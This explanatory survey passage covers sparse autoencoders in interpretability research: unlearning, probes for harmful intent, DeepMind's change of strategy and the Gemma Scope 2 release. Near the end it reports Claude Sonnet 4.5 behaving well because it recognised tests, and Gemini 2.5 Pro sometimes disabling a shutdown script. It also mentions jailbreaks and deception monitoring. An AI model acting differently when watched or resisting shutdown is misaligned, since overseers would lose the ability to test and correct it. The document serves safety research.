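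To find relevant latents, they compared how often each one fired on text about biological weapons and on Wikipedia. They discarded any latent that fired on more than about 1 per cent of Wikipedia tokens, ranked the rest by how often each fired on the weapons text, and took the top 10, 20 or 50. Whenever one of these latents fired, they set its activation to a fixed negative value.

Setting it to zero did not work. Farrell and colleagues show this with one latent from an SAE they had trained on the first-generation Gemma 2B. It fires on text about evolution and selective pressure, and one question asks why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The right answer was A:

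| Value of the latent | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, with probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | almost unchanged |
| −10 to −15 | moving from A to C |
| −18 to −20 | C, with probability above 0.99 |

The model became certain of a wrong answer, whereas it would have started guessing if it had forgotten the fact. The change also depended on the order of the options, and worked in 19 of the 24 orders.

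The rival method was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model to distort its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text. On Gemma 2 2B, both methods could lower the WMDP score by similar amounts. The SAE method did more damage to unrelated knowledge, measured with questions on American history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but added less loss on ordinary web text. It added less loss there because the intervention has no effect where the chosen latents are inactive, and they are inactive on most of an average web page. The damage to other subjects matters more to someone who wants a model that still answers questions.

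Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' directions mattered, or whether any large push at the right moment would work. They used the biology latents to determine when to intervene, but pushed along the directions of random latents. On Gemma 2 2B, this unlearned much less and increased loss more, so the directions mattered. On the first Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well, so the SAE helped only by determining when to disrupt the model.

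Even a perfect version of this method would have limited use for open models, because the knowledge stays in the weights and anyone who has them can run the model without the SAE. The method makes more sense for a company that runs the model on its own servers.

Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening would have to change a lot before unlearning with SAEs could compete with fine-tuning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) claims success for a related method, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) continues the same line of work. The 2024 results are weak evidence against later methods because they come from two small models, and the main comparison with RMU used a single SAE at one layer. They do show that finding latents about biology is much easier than removing a model's knowledge of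 biology without side effects.

### Blocking regular expressions

The best positive result comes from a software company's problem. The company used a language model to write fuzz tests, which check a program by feeding it many unusual inputs, and didn't want the tests to contain regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text. *Sam Marks's Shortform* reports that the company had tried better prompts and a second model to rewrite the answers, and had given up on both. In *sieve coding*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) used SAE latents to detect when the model was about to write a regular expression and to steer it away.

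Their baselines included detection and steering with directions from supervised probes trained on purpose-built datasets. The SAE method did better. Kantamneni and colleagues, who were looking hard for cases like this, accept it as a success in a setting with few labelled examples. Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought that if the result was right, it would be the first known use of SAEs on a problem someone had run into.

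It is less clear whether Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs would do as well. The team trained its own SAEs for the tests on Llama 3.1 8B's chat model, using a billion tokens of Python code and instructions about code. Training took about nine hours on an A100, a common data-centre GPU, so a specialised SAE may be practical for a narrow task.

The task also suits SAEs unusually well, for three reasons that don't apply to making a model less deceptive. Regular expressions look different from most other code, so a few latents can detect them. A short script can check whether the model has stopped writing them. And the intervention should do nothing most of the time, which is easy to arrange with a latent that is usually zero.

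The study left out at least one simple alternative. A program could check the code every hundred tokens or so and, if a regular expression appeared, go back and insert a comment telling the model not to use one. The company had not put the SAE method into production. One success on one narrow behaviour is limited evidence about SAEs in general, and a probing study that covered 113 tasks found no advantage on average.

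## DeepMind's own test and its decision to deprioritise SAEs, 2025

While other groups were comparing SAEs with simpler methods, the team behind Gemma Scope tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe did better. Smith and colleagues published the result in March 2025, in a post that also gave advice on training SAEs for chat models and announced that the team would do less research on SAEs.

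### Why the team wanted a practical task

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's latents against. Smith and colleagues did not doubt that SAEs find far more structure than chance would. But anyone who types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia will see active latents with no clear explanation, and it is hard to know how much that matters.

One hope for SAEs was that they would recover the definitive set of concepts a model uses. By 2025 the DeepMind team thought that current SAEs were far from doing so, and was unsure that such a set exists. A more modest hope was that an approximate description would be enough to debug a strange failure, or to tell whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. This second hope is easier to test. The team reasoned that if SAEs are eventually going to help with such hard problems, they should already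 make something possible that other methods can't easily do.

The team therefore looked for a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and gave SAEs a realistic chance of success. Even coming close to a good baseline would have been encouraging if SAEs worked in a different way. A failure would still leave a test for future SAEs, as happened when the unlearning experiment by Farrell and colleagues became part of SAEBench.

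Smith and colleagues chose to test how well probes work on unfamiliar data. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can pick up many accidental clues in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE latents, each standing for one concept, should pick up fewer. They expected the linear probe to do well on data like its training set, and hoped the SAE probe would do better on data that differed from it.

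### Detecting harmful intent

The probe's task was to detect harmful user requests. The label describes the request, not the model's response, so a harmful prompt is still labelled harmful even if a jailbreak gets the model to comply.

The training and test prompts came from different collections, and the team disguised them in different ways:

| | Training and validation | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
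| Source of the prompts | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks added to harmful prompts | four | two others |
| Changes that make a harmful prompt harmless | asking how many words it contains; telling the model to ignore it in a list of instructions | asking for it in capital letters; asking for synonyms of its key words |
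| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

Most of the jailbreaks asked the model to play a role. Where the team had jailbreaks of varying strength, it put the weaker ones in the training set to make the final test harder.

The harmless changes make the task more than a search for alarming words. A request to count the words in a dangerous instruction contains the whole instruction, but the user isn't asking for help with it. Suppose a latent fires equally strongly on all dangerous text, and a fifth of the harmless prompts contain such text (an invented share). The latent will separate harmful prompts perfectly from the other four-fifths and do no better than chance on the rest. Its AUROC, on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, will be

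$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

To get from 0.9 to 1 here, a probe needs to know what the user wants done with the text.

The team read the activations of the Gemma 2 9B chat model at layer 20, where probes were most reliable. Taking each latent's maximum value across the prompt generally worked best, but reading only the token that marks the end of the user's message was almost as good. They guess that the model gathers information about the prompt's harmfulness at that token. This might explain why taking the maximum helped so little, when it had given SAE probes an advantage in Anthropic's work on biological weapons.

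### The linear probe wins on unfamiliar prompts

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. Smith and colleagues were surprised that it did so well on a concept that seems so complicated, and considered this a useful result in its own right. A linear probe needs almost no extra compute because it runs on activations the model has already computed, so a company could use one to monitor a deployed model for unsafe behaviour.

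Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training set. In the SAEs that the team fine-tuned on conversations, the best latent came close to the linear probe in some cases, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap overall.

Combining latents helped a lot on familiar data. The team tried between 2 and 50 latents and chose them in two ways, which gave similar results. One was to rank latents by difference in average activation, as SAEBench does. The other was to train a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty, keep those with nonzero weights, and retrain without the penalty. Five latents closed most of the gap to the linear probe. About 20 fitted the training set and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, the reverse of what the team had predicted.

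In a further test, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. These probes could draw on every latent at once, so the restriction to a few latents no longer applied. They still fell short of a probe on the true activation, by these amounts:

| SAE | Training | Test, same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
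| After fine-tuning on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, as the rest of the experiment suggests, the loss out of distribution is considerable. The original probe ranks about one pair of prompts in 1,000 the wrong way round, and a loss of 0.048 would raise that to about one in 20. The loss on familiar data is tiny, so a researcher who tested only on that data would have concluded that the reconstruction preserved everything relevant.

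The experiment covers one concept in one model, and Smith and colleagues thought their setup might be too noisy to show small differences between SAEs. The gap between SAEs and linear probes is less likely to be noise, since it appeared in several versions of the test. It is also consistent with Kantamneni and colleagues' results on many other tasks, and with an Apollo Research study in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes.

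### Why the SAE probes transferred badly

A probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data. Some are noise, which disappears on any new example. Others are spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original kind of data and fail elsewhere. The rest are true signs of the concept. Noise wasn't the problem here, because both kinds of probe did well on new prompts from the original distribution. The SAE probes must therefore have relied more on spurious correlations, and Smith and colleagues offer four possible reasons:

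- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then need many latents to describe it.
- It may be a simple combination, but of concepts that the SAE has learned badly. Feature absorption is one way this can happen.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary, so that the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
- The dictionary may contain clean latents for the spurious patterns too. A probe that uses few latents then has no particular reason to choose the right ones.

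The team guessed that several of these were true at once. Better SAEs could fix the second and third. The first is more worrying, because safety researchers need to isolate concepts like harmful intent, and a method that can't do so even when it works as intended is of limited use to them. The linear probe's success would be hard to explain if harmful intent were just a vague idea that depends on who labels the data, though that is possible.

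The reconstruction test is evidence for the third explanation, since the reconstruction had lost or distorted something the linear probe needed, but it doesn't rule out the others. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt the reasoning behind their prediction, and were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

### A latent for question marks

The fourth explanation had already caused trouble in an early version of the experiment. When the team looked for latents that separated HarmBench from Alpaca, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, and the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could score well by checking for a question mark instead of detecting harm. The team removed this clue and other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, before running the tests described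 above.

This was the clearest benefit of SAEs in the project. Smith and colleagues say that if they had used only linear probes, they might never have noticed the problem except by reading through the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults by looking at the text on which a linear probe was most active, and the DeepMind team thought this would probably have worked here too. Cleaning the data also put SAEs at somewhat of a disadvantage in the comparison, because without it the linear probe would presumably have learned the same false clues and done worse on the out-of-distribution prompts.

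Because the fault is in the data, an SAE from a different model can be used to find it. A team training a probe for a large model with no SAEs could first run its dataset through Gemma 2 and look for suspicious latents. Smith and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, later supervised a similar project that used SAEs to compare text datasets, find correlations in them, group texts by a chosen property and search for texts.

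### What the team decided

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", which meant doing less work on understanding and improving SAEs. Smith and colleagues said they would keep SAEs as one of their tools, and that they did not think SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them. They also suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

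The DeepMind team found the harmful-intent result "disheartening but not enough to pivot" by itself. At around the same time, SAEs had also done badly in studies of probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, unlearning by Farrell and colleagues, and steering by Wu and colleagues. Most of the successes that included a proper baseline were on narrow problems, such as blocking regular expressions. SAEs also had known faults, including absorption and latents that fail to fire on text where they should.

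Smith and colleagues wrote that they found it hard to decide how much any one result should count. A single failure is weak evidence because the task may not suit SAEs, and a single success may be cherry-picked. They therefore argued from the overall record. If SAEs were a large step forward, researchers should not have had such trouble finding important tasks on which SAEs beat the alternatives. Hope for such an advance had also justified the heavy spending on SAEs, so they could be a disappointment even if they were occasionally useful.

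The team advised researchers who stayed with SAEs to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which had been the main aim of the JumpReLU work, and more on finding out what makes SAEs fail in practical tasks. They thought Matryoshka SAEs were a good example, because a fairly small change to the training loss had substantially reduced absorption. They also saw value in SAEs that needed less compute but were still of acceptable quality, and in other ways of grouping activations that achieved a similar effect.

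In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers were already turning to more practical work, and the company was hiring for a new Applied Interpretability subteam that would use models' internal activations to make its products safer. The SAE team planned to study how training changes a model, how deception works in models deliberately trained to deceive, and how to interpret models that reason at length before they answer. The team said it might return to SAEs if their core problems became easier to solve.

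### Was the linear probe bound to win?

One reader of the post objected that the test was unfair. The researchers had started with a human concept and clean labelled examples, and a linear probe is more or less the ideal tool for finding such a concept. An SAE discards some of the activation before its probe is applied. The reader added that the model might use a slightly different concept, which the reader called "schmarmful intent". If the SAE has a latent for that concept, it has found what the model really represents but will still do worse than the linear probe on the test.

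The reader imagined the two concepts having a correlation of 0.98. If each applies to half of all prompts, they disagree on 1 per cent of them. A latent that detected the model's concept perfectly would then have an AUROC of 0.99 for the human one, below the linear probe's 0.999, even though the SAE had made no error. The reader suggested testing predictions of what the model will do next instead, for example whether it will refuse after it has read part of the prompt.

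The objection is strong for familiar data, where the team also expected the linear probe to win, but weaker for unfamiliar data. A method with less information can generalise better if the missing information is mostly misleading, and the team hoped this would be true of a probe on a few latents. A better argument is that human and model concepts may not match, and the experiment can't settle whether they do.

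Nanda gave a partial answer in an exchange on X that Marks copied into the comments. He argued that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He thought poor results on that task counted against SAEs, whether because harmful intent wasn't one of the model's own concepts or because the SAEs had learned it badly. He would have been happy with a result slightly below the linear probe's, but he thought a large gap showed that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. He also said that team members disagreed about how much weight to give this experiment.

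### Marks on what the experiment tested

In the same exchange, Tom McGrath of Goodfire questioned the focus on SAEs specifically. He was excited about unsupervised learning, in which methods aren't told what to look for, because he saw it as the only way to learn something new about a model. Nanda replied that this hope was still promising, but that SAEs were originally also supposed to represent concepts crisply and, ideally, break a model's activations down completely. The harmful-intent test was meant to check those further claims.

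Marks disagreed that it did. He thought that even an SAE with a clear latent for everything in the model might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He read the experiment as testing whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. That would be a fact about classifiers, and he had never seen a strong reason to expect it. He was grateful for the experiment but thought interpretability researchers had often picked tasks where their methods were unlikely to be especially useful.

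He also disagreed about what it means when a simple method does as well as an SAE. Marks said it can mean that SAEs are less impressive than they seemed, or that the problem didn't need interpretability. He thought the second explanation applied to a linear probe if the researcher only uses it to classify and never studies the direction it finds. If such a probe wins, that should lower one's opinion of interpretability in general, not of SAEs in particular. Conmy, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, agreed with much of this and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole, but he still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort put into them.

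Marks argued that interpretability could have practical applications without completely describing a model, and that if it is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. He was content to treat SAEs as an elaborate form of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms. A member of the DeepMind team had described them similarly, as helpful for a first look but liable to draw the boundaries between concepts in odd places, and added that a supervised method will probably give better results once a researcher has a hypothesis. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features had good reason to change their minds.

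The remaining disagreement was about where the value of interpretability lies. Marks thought that discovering unanticipated problems might account for only about 35 per cent of it. He expected more from cases in which researchers know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it. For example, one model might give the answer it believes, while another gives the answer it thinks the human believes. The two behave identically whenever the human is right, so researchers cannot use data from those cases to train a probe to distinguish them.

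The gender test in SAEBench comes from an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues. In their collection of short biographies, gender and profession were fully correlated, so a classifier had no examples that would teach it to tell them apart. An SAE could still help, because a person could read descriptions of its latents and remove those about gender. Marks considered experiments like this, in which people use their understanding of latents to decide which to keep, a fair test of interpretability. DeepMind instead selected the latents for its probes automatically, using labelled examples.

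The example was easier than it looked, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases, but did not refute the general argument. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, since a team willing to put serious effort into interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better data. The harmful-intent experiment can't settle this disagreement, because its training set had thousands of labelled examples that separated the concept from everything else, and the cases Marks cares about lack such examples.

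### The strategy of December 2025

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September, reported that Nanda now thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December, the Google DeepMind team said it had given up on the goal of reverse engineering networks almost completely, and would work directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe.

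SAEs were its main example of how research can go wrong. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by curves of reconstruction against sparsity. The curves improved, but nobody could say how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, or what a slightly lower error would let it do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

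The team now recommends starting with a "proxy task", an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards a more distant goal. Such a task can still be about understanding, as when one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to discover it. The team does not accept lower reconstruction error as a proxy task, because it sees no clear connection between lower error and anything people want to achieve. The team remains interested in SAE research that aims to uncover evidence of scheming.

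Its summary of the evidence on SAEs is close to what Marks and his DeepMind correspondent had agreed on in March. SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses; Ferrando and colleagues, for example, came across latents for unknown names while studying hallucination. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, they do better to build a dataset for it. Google DeepMind mentions one partial exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information, though the other methods did better when all the data was in English.

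A case from Anthropic shows what the team means by practical work. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well because it recognised them. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations while it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

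That figure is somewhat uncertain, since the direction might contain something related to misalignment and so cause the bad behaviour itself. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doesn't think this happened. The method interested the team because it needed only one pair of prompts, and SAEs had done no better. In 2024 the team would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one.

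The Sonnet 4.5 case also bears on the argument with Marks. It is hard to write tests that a capable model won't recognise, so better data may not solve this problem, which makes it similar to the ones he had in mind. The team has adopted other problems of this kind. In one project it supervised, every training example contained a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. So the two sides now agree more about which problems to work on, but the Sonnet 4.5 case suggests that such problems don't automatically favour SAEs.

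Google DeepMind therefore advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, including some that don't examine the model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team began by reading the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The model seemed confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority, the model always complied, and the team did not investigate further.

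Several readers thought the new strategy gave up too much. One argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, and that demanding a plan for impact steers people away from fundamental science. The team concedes that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much open-ended research to do. But they argue that researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher to join the field will probably achieve more with a practical project. Another reader warned that simple methods may work now only because current models are easy to trick. This is also a fair concern about the verdict on SAEs, since nearly all the evidence comes from models much weaker than those the team worries about.

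### Work since then

A companion piece from Google DeepMind lists the areas the team now considers most promising. One is finding out why a model misbehaved, especially whether it was scheming or confused. Another is monitoring, where linear probes are attractive because they need so little compute. The team also thinks interpretability has neglected models that reason at length. Most existing methods explain a single step of computation, but these models generate thousands of tokens, each sampled partly at random. The piece includes SAEs as one of several ways to generate hypotheses.

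The 2026 updates follow this plan. The group now calls itself the Language Model Interpretability team. Josh Engels, who had earlier studied Gemma Scope's reconstruction errors, is an author of several of its posts. In one post, the team built very simple AI agents that reliably found interesting differences in behaviour between two models. In others, it looks for the stage of training that gives Gemini its safety-relevant properties. The team attributes many of these properties to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and has tried filtering out some of the examples.

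The team is still interested in reading activations. In March 2025 it called interpreting the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem, and some of Nanda's latest projects return to it with other tools. One is WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that tests how well a tool can translate a model's intermediate calculations into text. Another examines DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that generates text by diffusion and passes vectors as well as tokens from one step to the next. If nobody can interpret those vectors, people who monitor only the model's text will miss much of its reasoning.

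## Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, December 2025

The DeepMind team released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, nine months after announcing that it would do less fundamental research on SAEs. The collection is much larger than the first Gemma Scope and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In the technical paper, Google says the team was "encouraged by the quality of open-source research enabled by our prior release" and wanted to speed that research up. The announcement gives three examples, on hallucination, on secrets held in a model and on training safer models.

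This is compatible with the March decision, because most of the techniques in the new release had already been published, several by other groups. The team mainly had to make them work at a large scale. Similarly, in its list of open problems for other researchers, the team hopes that people will use the release to debug strange behaviour in models and trace large circuits, and says it is less excited about new SAE designs.

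Gemma 3 is also more capable than Gemma 2, and the first Gemma Scope release covered only three layers of Gemma 2 27B. Google argues that some behaviours appear only in larger models. Its example is C2S-Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model that helped find a possible route to a cancer therapy, although Gemma Scope 2 has no SAEs for that model.

### What the release contains

The release has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of every model, and a wider choice of settings at four layers. Those four are at about 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the model's depth:

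| Gemma 3 model | Number of layers | Layers with the wider choice |
|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 5, 9, 12, 15 |
| 1B | 26 | 7, 13, 17, 22 |
| 4B | 34 | 9, 17, 22, 29 |
| 12B | 48 | 12, 24, 31, 41 |
| 27B | 62 | 16, 31, 40, 53 |

The next table shows what exists for each of these models. Everything in it comes in one version for the base model and another for the chat model. (Google rounds some widths differently and writes 64K, 256K and 512K for 65K, 262K and 524K.)

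| Type | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at all three sites | every layer | 16K, 262K | 10, 100 |
| SAEs at all three sites | the four layers | 16K, 65K, 262K, and 1M for the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders | every layer | 16K, 262K | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders | the four layers | 16K, 65K, 262K | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | the four layers together | 65K, 262K, 524K, 1M | 50, 150 |
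| Cross-layer transcoders (270M and 1B only) | all layers together | 262K, 524K | 50, 150 |

Each layer has 12 SAEs, covering three sites, two widths and two sparsity levels. Across 188 layers and two versions of each model, there are about 4,500 SAEs, compared with just over 2,000 in the whole first release. This total excludes the transcoders and the wider range of SAEs at four layers. At those four layers, the team also trained one combination of width and L0 from several random starting points, so that researchers can check which latents appear in every run.

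Google says Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters, and believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. The first release stored 20 pebibytes (about 22.5 petabytes), so storage grew nearly fivefold.

The parameter figure must be a loose lower limit. A 262K SAE for the 27B model's residual stream has 2 × 262,144 × 5,376 weights, or about 2.8 billion. The release has 248 of these (62 layers, two sparsity levels, two versions of the model), which together have about 700 billion parameters. The SAEs of the same width for the MLP outputs add another 700 billion, so these two groups alone exceed 1 trillion.

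### Matryoshka training against absorption

Feature absorption happens because an SAE can save an active latent by letting a specific latent take over from a general one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss to remove most of the benefit. They put the latents in a fixed order and chose several cut-off points, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and so on up to the full width. The latents before each cut-off have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, like a small doll that is complete without the larger ones around it. With $\mathcal{M}$ as the set of cut-offs, the reconstruction part of the loss is

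$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Take the earlier example of the word "short", whose activation is $s$ ("starts with S") plus $w$ (the word itself). Suppose the general latent for S comes before the first cut-off and the specific latent for "short" comes after it:

| | Clean SAE | Absorbing SAE |
|---|---|---|
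| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the small dictionary | $s$ | 0 |
| Error of the small dictionary | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary SAE has only the full dictionary, so absorption saves one active latent without increasing the error. In a Matryoshka SAE, absorption also adds 1 to the small dictionary's error. If the general concept has strength $a$ instead of 1, absorption adds $a^2$ to the error and reduces the sparsity penalty by the coefficient $\lambda$. With an L0 penalty, activating a latent lowers the loss only if $a^2$ is greater than $\lambda$. In this example, absorption would therefore raise the loss for any concept strong enough to activate a latent.

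The protection works only if the cut-off falls between the two latents. If both come before the first cut-off, the small dictionary can also use the absorbing pair, and the extra error disappears. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that latents in the same part of a Matryoshka SAE can still be redundant or hard to interpret, and that a new training run may not produce the same latents.

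Bussmann and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data like that of Chanin and colleagues, where an ordinary SAE showed absorption but a Matryoshka SAE did not. Absorption also appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" because another latent fired on it instead.

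On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption rates than standard ones and explained slightly less variance. These results and SAEBench's are the main evidence for using the method in Gemma Scope 2. Google says the method fixes certain flaws found in the first release, but the technical paper does not measure absorption in the new SAEs, and it lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem.

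The technical paper shows that the ordering had an effect. In the 1B model's SAEs, latents early in the order fire considerably more often than later ones, as expected if the early ones are more general, though the order does not follow frequency exactly.

Matryoshka SAEs for the older models are available elsewhere. Researchers used compute left over from MATS, an AI safety training programme, to train them for every residual-stream layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B, and released them in *a bunch of matryoshka saes*.

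### Latents that fire on too many tokens

In the same March 2025 post that announced the change of priorities, Smith and colleagues traced the first release's very frequently firing latents to the L0 penalty. The penalty depends only on the sum of all firing frequencies, so the loss does not discourage a latent from firing very often if that reduces the reconstruction error.

They added a term that grows with the square of each frequency. With $p_i$ as the firing frequency of latent $i$ and $p_0$ as a chosen scale, the penalty has the form

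$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right)$$

For rare latents, the second term is negligible and the penalty works as before. If $p_0$ is 10 per cent, the penalty is 1 per cent higher than the plain L0 penalty for a latent that fires on 0.1 per cent of tokens, and five times as high for one that fires on 40 per cent.

Smith and colleagues tried this on SAEs with 131K latents at layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model. It removed nearly all the very frequent latents, left the rest of the frequency distribution largely unchanged, and slightly increased reconstruction error at a given L0. The new SAEs also tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs on automated interpretability when latents were weighted by how often they fire, but there was no clear pattern without that weighting.

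The team was unsure that this was an improvement, because the SAE might simply split a frequent latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. Splitting does lower the penalty. With $p_0$ at 10 per cent, a latent that fires on 40 per cent of tokens adds $0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0$ to the penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$. Four latents that each fire on a different quarter of those tokens add only $4 \times (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8$, and L0 stays the same.

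A reader raised a similar objection in the comments on the post's section *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. The reader suspected that frequent latents might represent something the model uses on most tokens, in which case splitting them would make the dictionary less accurate even if its interpretability scores rose. The team replied that this was quite plausible and that it would probably have checked further if it had continued SAE work.

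Three months later, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) presented evidence in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many frequent latents are real. They studied latents in the Gemma 2 2B SAEs that fire on more than a tenth of tokens. They removed these latents' directions from the layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no frequent latents. Removing the same number of ordinary latents' directions did not have this effect, so the frequent latents seem to come from something in the residual stream and not from the training procedure.

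Sun and colleagues could also say what some of them do:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. This information is always relevant, so it makes sense for a model to represent it on every token.
- One pair at layer 25 closely follows how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing it made the model's predictions more confident.
- Others, near the end of the model, promote tokens that start with a particular letter.
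- Some in the middle layers seem to change their meaning with the text. In one passage, a pair at layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

For the last group, Sun and colleagues steered the model with each latent and asked a language model to judge which of the pair's meanings the resulting text matched. When the judge was given examples of the pair's activity from the same passage, its answers about the layer 12 pair were uncertain in 4 per cent of cases. With examples from other passages, they were uncertain in 71 per cent. This uncertainty could also mean that the latents have one general meaning that nobody has worked out, a possibility Sun and colleagues found difficult to rule out.

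Frequent latents usually come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that is sometimes above its average and sometimes below it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) proves that, in the simple case of a single quantity, the best SAE uses one latent if the quantity is usually zero and two opposite latents if it is rarely zero. Only one latent of a pair fires at a time, which fits the finding that frequent latents never fire on more than half of all tokens.

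Gemma Scope 2 uses an aggressive version of the penalty. Google found no latents that fired on more than a tenth of about 51 million tokens. But a signal such as position in the text is presumably still present in Gemma 3. To represent it on every token, an SAE would need at least ten latents, each active on no more than a tenth of the tokens. Otherwise the signal ends up in the reconstruction error. The technical paper does not test which of these happens, but either way, a researcher studying position or confidence in Gemma 3 probably won't find a single pair of latents for it.

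### Setting L0 directly

For Gemma Scope 2, the team set a target L0 for each SAE instead of varying the sparsity coefficient. It used a variant of the quadratic penalty from the JumpReLU paper, with $L_0^\star$ as the target. Google prints the loss as

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\big(L_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

and explains that the factor $2/L_0^\star$ makes the pressure on L0 roughly equal to that of the ordinary penalty $\lambda L_0$ when L0 is twice the target. The formula does not have this property. The ordinary penalty has a slope of $\lambda$ with respect to L0, and the printed one has a slope of

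$$\frac{4\lambda}{L_0^\star}\,\big(L_0 - L_0^\star\big)$$

At $L_0 = 2L_0^\star$, the slope is $4\lambda$, four times the stated value. With a target L0 of 50, the slope reaches $\lambda$ at an L0 of 62.5 instead of 100. A factor of $1/(2L_0^\star)$ would give the stated slope, so the factor in the paper may be a misprint.

The difference doesn't affect the released SAEs, since it only changes what a given value of $\lambda$ means. Anyone implementing the formula as printed should probably divide $\lambda$ by four to get the intended penalty. Most other training settings are the same as in 2024, but the sparsity coefficient now rises over the first 50,000 steps instead of 10,000.

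### Chat SAEs trained on real replies

For the chat models, the team followed its advice from March by fine-tuning the base model's SAEs on conversations. It took the user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each Gemma 3 chat model write the replies.

Every base SAE now has a chat counterpart that started from the same weights. A researcher who finds an interesting latent in the 4B base model can compare it with the same-numbered latent in the chat model to see what has changed. The match between the two is only a first guess, because fine-tuning can change what a latent responds to.

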